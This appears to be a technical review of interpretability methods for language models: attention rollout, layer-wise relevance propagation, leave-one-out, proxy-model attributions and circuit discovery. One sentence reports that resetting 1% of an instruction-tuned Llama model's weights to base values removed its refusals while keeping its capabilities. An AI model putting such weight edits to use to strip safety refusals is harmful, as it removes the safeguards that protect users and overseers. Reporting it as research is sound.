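Suppose a two-layer model processes a prompt of two tokens. In the first layer, the second token gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.4 to itself. In the second layer, it gives 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix changes these shares to 0.3 and 0.7 in the first layer and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. The first token can attend only to itself, so its share of the second token's final state is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The second token's own share is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

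An attention weight determines how much of a token's value vector a head brings in, but rollout doesn't use the vector's contents. If a head's value vectors are all zero, the head adds nothing to the output, whatever its attention weights. Two models that differ only in where such a head attends would always produce the same text but could have different rollouts. Rollout also doesn't use the output scores, so it can't show that one clause favoured "Yes" and another favoured "No".

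Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, takes more of the model into account. It starts with the output score and distributes it backward through the layers, keeping the total constant. If unit j in one layer has relevance R(j), the units in the layer below share it in proportion to what they contributed to j:

R(i) = Σ over j of [x(i)w(i, j) ÷ Σ over k of x(k)w(k, j)] × R(j).

Here x(i) is the value of unit i and w(i, j) is the weight that connects it to unit j. In practice, a small term added to the denominator prevents division by zero. If a unit has inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 3 and 1, the contributions are 6 and 1, so the inputs receive six sevenths and one seventh of its relevance.

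Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works well for sums, but its result for a product can depend on how a program groups the factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with x1 × x2 × x3 at the values 2, 3 and 4. The standard rule splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so each input's share depends on which two are multiplied first.

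| Order of multiplication | Output | Relevance of x1, x2, x3 | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 × x2) × x3 | 24 | 6, 6, 12 | 24, 24, 24 |
| x1 × (x2 × x3) | 24 | 12, 6, 6 | 24, 24, 24 |

You et al. then built two small attention networks that classified handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and outputs but multiplied their attention matrices in a different order. Relevance scores from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, had a correlation of only 0.79 between the two networks. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave the same scores for both networks.

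The experiment required attention without softmax, because the softmax in an ordinary transformer sits between the two multiplications and prevents regrouping, so it is unclear how much this problem affects real language models. Implementation invariance also does not guarantee accuracy. Integrated gradients is implementation invariant, but in the same experiment it had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

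### A new architecture may need new rules

LRP needs a rule for each type of operation, so a change of architecture can require a change to the method. Engineers couldn't simply apply the rule for sums to transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers left out the feed-forward blocks.

Attention is difficult because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the prompt. An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead split it equally between the two. The half that goes to the attention weights must then pass back through the softmax that produced them. If z(i) is a score before softmax and a(i) is the resulting attention weight, the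 rule is

R(z(i)) = z(i) × [R(a(i)) − a(i) × Σ R(a)],

where the sum runs over all the weights that the same softmax produced. Each score is itself a product of two vectors, called the query and the key, so AttnLRP splits its relevance equally again.

Neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP is clearly better. You et al. tested both sets of rules on BERT, an older transformer, with movie reviews. On short reviews, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out and AttnLRP had 0.22, but on long ones they were nearly equal at 0.26 and 0.25. They also removed words in order of relevance and scored how well each method separated important words from unimportant ones, with higher scores being better. AttnLRP did slightly better on short reviews (0.83 versus 0.79), and CP-LRP did better on long ones (6.75 versus 6.36).

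Mamba models need different rules because they have no attention layers. They are state-space models, which carry information forward in a running state h. At each token x(t), a Mamba layer computes

h(t) = A(t)h(t − 1) + B(t)x(t)

y(t) = C(t)h(t).

The matrices A, B and C depend on the input. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) began with a basic method that multiplies each input by its gradient, and looked for operations where the total relevance changed. They found three and wrote a new rule for each.

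| Operation | Why the total changes | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU activation, x × σ(x) | The factor σ(x) also changes with x | Treat σ(x) as a constant |
| State update | A, B and C depend on the input | Treat A, B and C as constants |
| Gate, which multiplies two signals | Each factor receives the relevance of the whole product | Halve the relevance |

For example, if the gate multiplies 3 by 4, the basic method gives each factor a relevance of 12, so the total is 24 although the output is 12. The new rule gives each factor 6, so the total equals the output.

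Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the methods with a word-removal test on movie reviews. On a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, their rules scored 1.157, earlier LRP rules applied directly scored 0.820, and a version of rollout adapted to Mamba scored 0.452. Removing words in random order scored 0.007. In a smaller Mamba model, leaving out the rule for the state update lowered the score from 1.978 to 0.577, while leaving out either of the other two rules lowered it by less than 0.3. The earlier rules were therefore still useful on the new architecture but less accurate, and reusing them would not have produced an error message.

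*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a more general method that may save engineers from writing rules for each architecture. It propagates relevance through the graph of basic operations that software libraries record when they compute gradients. But two programs that compute the same function can produce different graphs, so the method may still depend on the implementation.

Rollout also needs an adjustment for most current language models. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. In decoders, which generate text from left to right, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the first tokens in a prompt receive more attention and rollout overstates their importance. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

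### Parts that another model doesn't have

For component attribution, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) uses LRP to score individual attention heads in a transformer. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of scoring heads, feed-forward blocks and neurons. The most direct method replaces one component's value at a time and takes one forward pass per component.

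GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 144 attention heads, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 1,024 heads. A score for the fifth head in layer 20 of Llama can't be applied to GPT-2 small, which has no layer 20. Even in two models of the same shape, heads with the same number may do different work, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Researchers can look for a head that does similar work in another model, but they still have to measure its effect in that model.

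The problem is more obvious for individual weights. Arora and colleagues found that resetting 1% of the weights in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B to their base-model values stopped it from refusing requests, while it kept its capabilities. This is strong evidence about that model, but the list of weights would be meaningless for a Qwen or Gemma model.

### Reusing the procedure and its tests

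Although the values have to be recomputed, a team can usually keep the procedure. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, ran the same two attribution methods on several language models to study how the models translated ambiguous pronouns. For each model, they calculated the percentage of total attribution that fell on the earlier words that determined the right pronoun. Percentages don't depend on the scale of a model's scores, so the researchers could compare the models after computing each one's attributions separately.

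Whether a team can repeat a procedure depends on what access it has to the new model and how many passes it can afford.

| Method | Access needed | Passes to explain one answer | What the values depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Outputs | One forward pass, plus one for each piece removed | The function |
| Shapley values | Outputs | 2ⁿ forward passes for n pieces, or about n per sampled order | The function |
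| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | The function |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | One forward pass | The implementation |
| LRP | Weights and all internal values | One forward and one backward pass | The function and the implementation |
| Replacing components | Control over internal values | About one forward pass per component | The function and the model's own parts |

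The insurance team can therefore use only the first two methods on a commercial model. For a policy with 20 clauses, leave-one-out takes 21 runs per answer if the provider returns log-probabilities, and several times as many if the team has to estimate the effect from sampled answers.

Procedures for testing faithfulness, which check whether an attribution reflects what the model does, also carry over between models. In the word-removal test, researchers remove the highest-scoring words first and record how quickly the output changes, then start again with the lowest-scoring words. If the attribution is good, removing the highest-scoring words first has a much larger effect. The test score is the difference between the two effects.

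For components, Arora and colleagues let the k highest-scoring ones work normally and give all the others their values from a different prompt. If D(k) is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers in that state, then

faithfulness = (D(k) − D(0)) ÷ (D(all) − D(0)).

A value of 1 means that those k components restore the whole difference.

An attribution method that tests well on one model may not work on another. In Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer transformer, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word. On BERT, You et al. found that its correlation with the effect of leaving out each word was only 0.08 for short reviews and 0.04 for long ones. The studies used different tasks, ways of removing words and types of correlation, so the change of model may not explain the whole drop. Still, the first result would have been a poor guide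 to how rollout performed on BERT.

A poor result can also be hard to interpret, because these tests, like leave-one-out, may give the model unnatural prompts. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find a test that separated the effect of unnatural prompts from faults in the model or in the attribution method. For a new model, the team should at least check that removing the highest-scoring clauses changes the answer more than removing the same number of randomly chosen clauses.

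## How closely do input attributions agree between models?

Recomputing attributions takes many model runs, which is expensive on a large commercial model. The insurance team would save money if it could compute them on a small open model, called a proxy, and apply them to the commercial one. Two models' attributions for the same prompt are usually similar, but often not similar enough to substitute one for the other. They agree most when one sentence in the prompt determines the answer, and much less on the attributions of single words.

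### What an attribution measures inside a model

In the first section's notation, where z is the rescaled last hidden state and u(t) is a token's fixed vector, the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are

log P(Yes) − log P(No) = z · (u(Yes) − u(No)) = z · v.

The log-odds equal the projection of z onto v, multiplied by the length of v. Since v is the same for every prompt, the log-odds depend only on how far z extends along v's direction, called the answer direction.

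Removing a piece of the prompt changes the hidden state from z to z′. If Δz is the difference z − z′, the piece's leave-one-out attribution is

z · v − z′ · v = Δz · v = |Δz| × |v| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between Δz and v. Since |v| is constant, the attribution depends on how far the removal moves the hidden state and on how well that movement lines up with the answer direction.

The flood clause from the first section had an attribution of 1.5. Suppose v is (1, 0) and removing the clause changes the hidden state from (2, 3) to (0.5, 1), so the log-odds fall from 2 to 0.5. The difference Δz is (1.5, 2), which has a length of 2.5 and a cosine of 0.6 with v, so the attribution is 2.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.5. In a second model with the same v, removing the clause might give a Δz of (0.7, 2.4). That is also 2.5 long, but its cosine with v is only 0.28, so the attribution is 0.7. Removing the clause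 moves both hidden states equally far but changes the second model's log-odds less than half as much.

### Eleven models on the same questions

Chlenski and colleagues compared the attributions of eleven models on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a short passage. The models were four sizes of Qwen2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers removed each sentence of each prompt in turn, including the instructions and the question, making 27,516 removals in all. They also removed single words in a sample of 10,000 cases.

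They measured agreement with r², the square of the correlation between two models' values. It is the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear function of the other's can account for, so 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. A difference in scale doesn't lower r², which matters because GPT-4.1's log-odds go beyond ±30, while Llama-3.1-8B's stay within ±10.

| Quantity compared between models | Models | Median r² |
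|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | All eleven | 0.718 |
| Attributions of sentences | All eleven | 0.451 |
| Attributions of single words | All eleven | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each sentence | Five open models | 0.904 |
| Size of the hidden-state change | Five open models | 0.843 |
| Alignment with the answer direction | Five open models | 0.201 |

The log-odds agreed more closely than the sentence attributions in all 55 pairs of models. Attribution agreement ranged from 0.031 to 0.826 and was highest between Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B. The researchers also tested three other benchmarks, and across all settings the log-odds agreed more closely in 360 of 385 comparisons.

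Random variation explains very little of the disagreement. The commercial GPT models gave slightly different values when the researchers ran them again, which limits how well any other model can match them. Even for the noisiest pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, this only capped r² at 0.913. Adjusting every pair for its cap raised the median r² only slightly, from 0.451 to 0.455.

Some of the agreement, however, does not depend on what the sentences say. The researchers shuffled one model's attributions among pieces that had the same role and position in the prompt, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The median r² was still 0.175, mostly because of the question, since removing it pushes any model away from the answer it had given. For passage sentences alone, shuffling left an r² of only 0.017, compared with 0.404 for the real attributions, so the moderate agreement about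 passages does depend on what the sentences say.

### Agreement on answers can look like agreement on confidence

The r² for log-odds is high partly because the questions fall into two groups, so the comparison does not clearly show that models agree on answers but not on input attributions.

Suppose two models' log-odds both average 5 on questions whose answer is true and −5 on questions whose answer is false. Within each group, the two models' values vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 2. If the groups are the same size, the correlation over all questions is 25 ÷ (25 + 4) = 0.86, which gives an r² of 0.74. Yet once we know the correct answer, knowing one model's log-odds doesn't help us predict the other's. This effect raises the correlation between attributions much less, because each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the group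 average cancels.

Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each group.

| Questions included | Median r² of log-odds | Median r² of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models correct, answer is true | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models correct, answer is false | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within each group, most of the gap between log-odds and attributions disappears. Among questions that both models get right, attributions agree much better than log-odds do, but only when true and false answers are considered separately. When they are pooled, log-odds agree better, at 0.883 against 0.586 for attributions.

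The attribution figures barely change between the first three rows, so there is still reason to be cautious about proxies. The interpretation of the 0.718 does change, because it mostly reflects that the models give the same answers. It is still useful for choosing a proxy, because pairs of models with similar log-odds also tended to have similar attributions (rank correlation 0.94 over the 55 pairs).

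### Attention agrees between models but says little about the answer

The five open models distributed their attention over the prompt in much the same way, with a median r² of 0.904. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose answers had little in common with the other models', attended to the same parts of the prompt. But one model's attention accounted for almost none of the variation in another's attributions, with a median r² of 0.002.

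This comparison may somewhat understate the relationship, because attention is never negative, whereas an attribution is negative if a sentence counts against "true". The researchers therefore also compared attention with the size of each attribution, ignoring its sign. The r² rose to 0.199, partly because the question receives the most attention and has the largest effect. For passage sentences alone it was 0.136, and 0.114 after a correction for sentence length. Attention weakly indicates how much a sentence matters, but barely indicates which answer it favours. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention through the layers, did worse, with an r² of 0.022 for the size of passage sentences' effects.

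The size of the hidden-state change is more informative. Across passage sentences, how far each removal moved an open model's hidden state accounted for 0.425 of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. The figure for all pieces is only 0.108, because removing an instruction moves the hidden state a long way but hardly changes the answer.

Instructions also inflate the agreement on the size of the change. They move every model's hidden state a lot, so shuffling values among pieces with the same role and position only lowered r² from 0.843 to 0.681. For passage sentences alone, the models' agreement on size was 0.599.

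The direction in which removing a sentence moves the hidden state can't fully explain why attributions differ between models, although the low agreement on alignment, 0.201, suggests it is the main difference. For passage sentences, the open models' alignment agreed at only 0.137, but their attributions agreed at 0.394. Attributions, which are the product of size and alignment, can agree better than alignment does because sentences that barely move the hidden state have unstable angles but contribute almost nothing to the correlation between attributions.

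### When an open model finds the right sentence

Agreement varies greatly from prompt to prompt, and a proxy model's attributions indicate where to expect it. In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as a proxy for GPT-4o. For each prompt, they found the sentence in the passage that most strongly supported Qwen's answer. They then ranked the prompts by that sentence's attribution, so the ranking required nothing from GPT-4o.

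The sentence with the largest effect on Qwen also had the largest effect on GPT-4o in 82% of the top third of prompts by strength of support, and in 47% of the rest. On the top third, picking a sentence at random would have matched 29% of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time, so some of Qwen's success can be achieved without a language model.

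The pattern held for all six hosted models in the study. Qwen matched them on 76% to 86% of its top third and 43% to 53% of the rest. Llama-3.1-8B was nearly as good a proxy. A second hosted model would not have been a better guide than Qwen, since two hosted models typically agreed on 78% of Qwen's top third and 49% of the rest.

A model's confidence in its answer is a poor substitute for this ranking, since it can be very high even when the answer doesn't depend on any one sentence. When the researchers sorted prompts by Qwen's confidence, the typical match was 57% for the most confident third and 61% for the others.

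The method works mainly when the answer is "true", probably because the passage often states the relevant fact in one place. When the answer is "false" because the passage never mentions something, removing a sentence can't reveal the omission. On Qwen's high-support prompts, the match was 80% to 90% for "true" answers but 53% to 68% for "false" ones. An insurance team would have the same difficulty with a claim that fails because no clause covers it.

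Proxies are also poor at explaining errors that they don't share. When a hosted model gave a wrong answer, its top sentence matched Qwen's on 66% to 80% of the high-support prompts if Qwen gave the same answer, but on only 40% to 49% if Qwen answered correctly. A more accurate proxy is least reliable when the hosted model makes a mistake, which is probably when the team would most want an explanation.

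### Small models that score a larger model's answer

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, obtained much closer agreement. Their aim was to make leave-one-out cheaper for long prompts, and one of their methods gives the work to a smaller model from the same family. The proxy doesn't write its own answer. It takes the answer R that the target wrote and computes, for each sentence,

log P(R with the full context) − log P(R without the sentence).

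On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the sentence attributions of Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.94 with those of Llama-3.1-70B. For a proxy with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.88. Squared for comparison with Chlenski and colleagues' results, these correlations give r² values of about 0.88 and 0.77.

The proxy needs only the text of the answer, so this works even if the target's provider returns no log-probabilities. But the team would then have no direct way to check the proxy's values against the target's.

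### Explanations fitted to random removals

Other methods remove several pieces at once. LIME makes many copies of a text, each with random words missing, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear function that predicts the output based on which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient in that function is its attribution.

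*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to the sentences of a context. In each run, it removes random sentences, half of them on average, and measures the probability p that the model still assigns to its original response. It then fits a linear function to log(p ÷ (1 − p)) using LASSO, which sets most weights to zero. Because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, this needs relatively few runs. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

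Random removal can detect the influence of repeated information that leave-one-out misses. Suppose the policy and its summary both state the flood exclusion, and the log-odds are 2 if either statement is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing one statement leaves the log-odds at 2, so leave-one-out gives each statement an attribution of 0. Over random removals, the log-odds average 2 when a given statement is present and 1 when it is missing, so an ordinary linear fit gives each statement a weight of 1.

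LIME is expensive because each explanation requires about 1,000 model runs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that explaining 50 long prompts on GPT-4o would cost more than $100. So they fitted LIME explanations on cheap models and tested how often the fitted function predicted the expensive model's answers on altered texts. The table gives results for classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative.

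| Model that LIME was fitted on | Share of Qwen2.5-32B's answers predicted | Share of Llama-3.1-70B's answers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26% | 42% |

Qwen2.5-7B's explanations were almost as good for Qwen2.5-32B as that model's own. But neither family nor size reliably predicted which models would be good proxies. For Llama-3.1-70B, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B was as good a proxy as Llama-3.1-8B and better than the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The smallest Qwen model did worse than chance for both targets, perhaps because it tends to give the opposite answer when words are missing.

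High percentages on this test don't show that two models rely on the same words. If a target answers "positive" for 85% of the altered texts, a function that gives every word a weight of zero and always predicts "positive" matches the target on 85% of them. The test also doesn't measure how strongly the target favours its answer.

Proxies also did well in more practical tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues used attributions to decide which worked examples to delete from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Over eight tasks, they could delete 36% to 70% of the examples using attributions from a Qwen2.5 proxy, 37% to 76% using GPT-4o's own attributions, and 25% to 61% by choosing at random.

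### Why the results differ

The results look less contradictory side by side. The first three rows of the next table compare small and large models within the Llama family, so model family can't explain the gap between them.

| Models compared | Task | Piece removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and three larger Llama models | BoolQ | One word | Median r² of 0.280 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and three larger Llama models | BoolQ | One sentence | Median r² of 0.450 |
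| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | One sentence | r² of about 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B | Film reviews | Random sets of words | 87% of answers predicted, against 90% |

The task probably accounts for much of the difference between BoolQ and HotpotQA. A HotpotQA context includes many irrelevant paragraphs, and the answer is often a name or date that appears in the text. Removing the sentence that contains it should make the answer less likely in almost any model, while removing an irrelevant sentence should change little. A few large values that both models share can produce a high correlation. Agreement on BoolQ is also higher when one sentence strongly supports the answer. On the third of prompts where this support was strongest for Llama-3.1-8B, its attributions for passage sentences had an r² of 0.57 with those of Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 0.16 on the rest. That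 is still well below the 0.88 for HotpotQA, so the type of prompt may not be the only cause. The two studies also measured different quantities. The BoolQ study used the log-odds of two fixed answers, and the HotpotQA study used the log-probability of a written answer.

Model family has a smaller effect on agreement. On BoolQ, the median r² for sentence attributions was 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them. The gap was larger for single words, with a median of 0.258 within families and 0.161 between them. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, models from different families agreed slightly more than models from the same family.

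Models usually agree less about smaller pieces of the input. Random variation doesn't explain the drop in agreement from sentences to words, because the drop was just as large among open models, which gave identical values on every run. But larger changes to the prompt don't guarantee agreement. Chlenski and colleagues replaced the entire system prompt, the general instructions that precede a question, on a benchmark that asks whether a statement follows from a text. The resulting shifts in log-odds had an average r² of only 0.092 between models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the r² was 0.095, although it was 0.840 for their log-odds under the same instructions.

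### Testing a proxy before relying on it

A team can start by comparing log-odds, which takes one run per prompt on each model and rules out clearly unsuitable proxies. The team then has to compare attributions directly, using the kind of prompt and the size of piece it wants to explain. For 50 policies with 20 clauses each, leave-one-out takes 1,050 runs of the commercial model.

The most useful figures are the r² for clauses alone, without the question and instructions, and how often both models have the same top clause. The team should compare this second figure with a simple alternative, such as choosing the clause that shares the most words with the question. If the proxy doesn't beat that alternative, it isn't worth running. The team should also look separately at prompts where the commercial model was wrong.

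Liu, Yu and colleagues propose a more formal test of whether a proxy model's explanations can stand in for the target's. They sample up to 50 inputs on which the two models agree and test, with 99% confidence, whether the proxy's explanations are at least 90% as accurate as the target's. If the proxy passes, they use it only for inputs where both models give the same answer, and compute the other explanations on the target. In their experiments, about 99% of the proxies that passed met the 90% standard. The guarantee covers average accuracy on one task, so individual explanations may still be wrong.

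If the target returns log-probabilities, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' test for attributions also works for a proxy's attributions. The test is to remove random sets of clauses from the target's prompt, add up the proxy's scores for the clauses that remain, and compute the rank correlation between these totals and the target's probability of giving its original answer.

Missing log-probabilities can distort any of these tests. The hosted models in Chlenski and colleagues' study returned log-probabilities for only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model gave "true" a probability close to 1, "false" sometimes didn't appear. Filling the gaps with an extreme value lowered the median r² between open and hosted models from 0.404 to 0.165. Leaving those cases out is better, but it excludes the answers to which the hosted model gives the highest probability.

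A proxy whose attributions can't replace the target's may still reduce the number of target runs by narrowing down which sentences to test. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used the proxy to score every sentence, kept the highest-scoring ones and recomputed their attributions on the target. The ten sentences that Llama-3.1-8B scored highest included 85% of those with unusually large attributions in Llama-3.1-70B. For the insurance team, this would reduce runs of the commercial model from 21 to about 11 per answer, and the reported attributions would come from the model that wrote the answer. But the recomputed values can differ from those for the full prompt because the method also removes the low-scoring sentences from the context.

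The test is worth repeating from time to time even if the team doesn't switch models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite produced identical attributions in five repeat runs, but their correlation with attributions collected about two months earlier, under the same model name, was 0.925. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.953 between repeat runs and 0.891 with the earlier attributions. Chlenski and colleagues attribute these shifts to changes the providers made to the hosted models in the meantime.

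## Do circuits and their components carry over between models?

Separately trained models sometimes solve a task with the same algorithm and develop the same kinds of components to run it. The particular attention heads and connections differ, so researchers have to find the circuit again in each model. Circuits also vary a good deal even within one model, which makes it hard to measure how similar two models' circuits are.

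### How researchers find a circuit

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge runs from each node to every later one, because a component's output stays in the residual stream, where all later components can use it.

They then write pairs of prompts. For subject–verb agreement, a clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and its corrupted version "The key on the cabinet". The measure of behaviour, m, is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones.

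The direct way to test an edge is to patch it. Researchers run the clean prompt, but give the receiving component the value that the sending component produced on the corrupted prompt, and record the change in m. This takes one forward pass per edge. Edge attribution patching estimates the same change for all edges at once. If z is the sender's output on the clean prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted one, and g is the gradient of m with respect to the receiver's input, then

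estimated change = (z′ − z) · g.

If z is (2, 1), z′ is (0, 1) and g is (0.3, 0.5), patching the edge should lower m by about 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give these values for every edge. The estimate is often inaccurate because the gradient can change between the two prompts. A refinement called EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several points between them, as integrated gradients does.

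Researchers rank the edges by the size of the estimated change and keep the top ones. They then give all the other edges corrupted values and compute the circuit's faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit restores the whole difference in m between the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85. Averaged over five models, the circuits they found contained 0.71% of the edges for subject–verb agreement and 3.00% for recalling the colour of an object.

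Some studies ablate components by setting their outputs to zero. Hanna and colleagues warn that models rarely produce such values, so a drop in performance may come from the unnatural input rather than the loss of an important component.

### Features and replacement models

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers build circuits from learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state h into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

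f = TopK(ReLU(Wh + b))

ĥ = Df.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, b and D so that ĥ is close to h. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) used 6,144 features for GPT-2 small, whose hidden states have 768 entries, and found that the best values of k were between 32 and 128.

A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at one layer help predict the outputs of that layer's block and every later one, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. They traced how the features of this "replacement model" affected each other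 and the answer to a given prompt. The traced connections form an attribution graph.

The replacement model imitates the blocks of one model, so another model needs its own transcoder. The software library *circuit-tracer* can compute a graph only for a model that already has a transcoder. Features from two separately trained dictionaries also have no built-in correspondence, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out, so feature 500 in one may be unrelated to feature 500 in the other. However, a learned linear map can translate some features between related models.

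Two attribution graphs can differ even when they describe the same model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a toy model with a known multi-step circuit. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but represented the circuit as a sum of single steps. The post also gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can produce sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. A difference between two models' graphs may therefore come from the transcoders.

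### The same algorithm, but different heads

Saying that a circuit carries over between two models can mean that they use the same algorithm, that they contain the same kinds of component, or that the same numbered component does the same job in both. Attention head numbers are arbitrary, so separately trained models can match only in their algorithms and kinds of component, and even these sometimes differ.

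The main early evidence comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To do this, some of the models' attention heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

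In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which helps it continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", was in layer 5 until late in training, when a head in layer 11 replaced it. The model could still do the tasks these heads had helped with. The head at a given position may therefore change function even within one training run.

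The algorithm for finding the right name was much more stable. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected kinds of head in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The smallest of these models differed slightly because it didn't use one kind of head that the others used to detect repeated names. All the models had the same training data and similar architectures, and the tasks were simple, so the result may not extend to other model families or harder tasks.

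Some kinds of attention head recur more widely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as widely accepted that many transformers develop heads that attend to the previous token. But *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) finds mixed evidence that whole circuits recur. It cites work in which models trained from different random starting weights developed qualitatively different circuits for modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should check a circuit across several training runs before treating it as definitive.

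### A reported similarity of 52% to 82%

Uddin and colleagues report that circuits for modular arithmetic are 52% to 82% similar across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. They matched features whose activations were correlated, then computed the Jaccard index. This is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, the index is 60 ÷ 140, or 43%.

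| Models compared | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

These values don't support the stated range. For modular arithmetic, similarity between families ranged only from 0.68 to 0.73. The 0.82 comes from comparing two Llama models, and the only 0.52 in the results is for WinoGrande.

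A bigger problem is that some of the values are impossible under the study's own definition. The modular-arithmetic circuits had 3,412 edges in Llama-7B and 8,923 in Llama-70B. Even if every edge in the smaller circuit had a match in the larger one, the index could be at most 3,412 ÷ 8,923 = 0.38, but the reported value is 0.82. For factual questions, the maximum is 0.53 and the reported value is 0.74. Either Uddin and colleagues counted matches in a way they don't describe, or some of the figures are wrong.

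The method has other weaknesses. It leaves out attention heads, and its features do not explain 15% to 20% of the variation in hidden states. Matching features by correlation may also produce some overlap between unrelated circuits, and the study reports neither the overlap expected by chance nor confidence intervals. The study is therefore weak evidence that circuits are more alike within a model family and for arithmetic, though this is plausible, and it does not support a specific percentage of overlap.

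### Circuits also differ within one model

Even an accurate measure of how similar two models' circuits are would be hard to interpret without knowing how much circuits vary within each model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant of the same task. They counted a failure only when faithfulness fell by more than random variation could explain.

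| Circuits that worked on the other variant | Pairs of variants | Median Jaccard index of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 7 | 0.45 |

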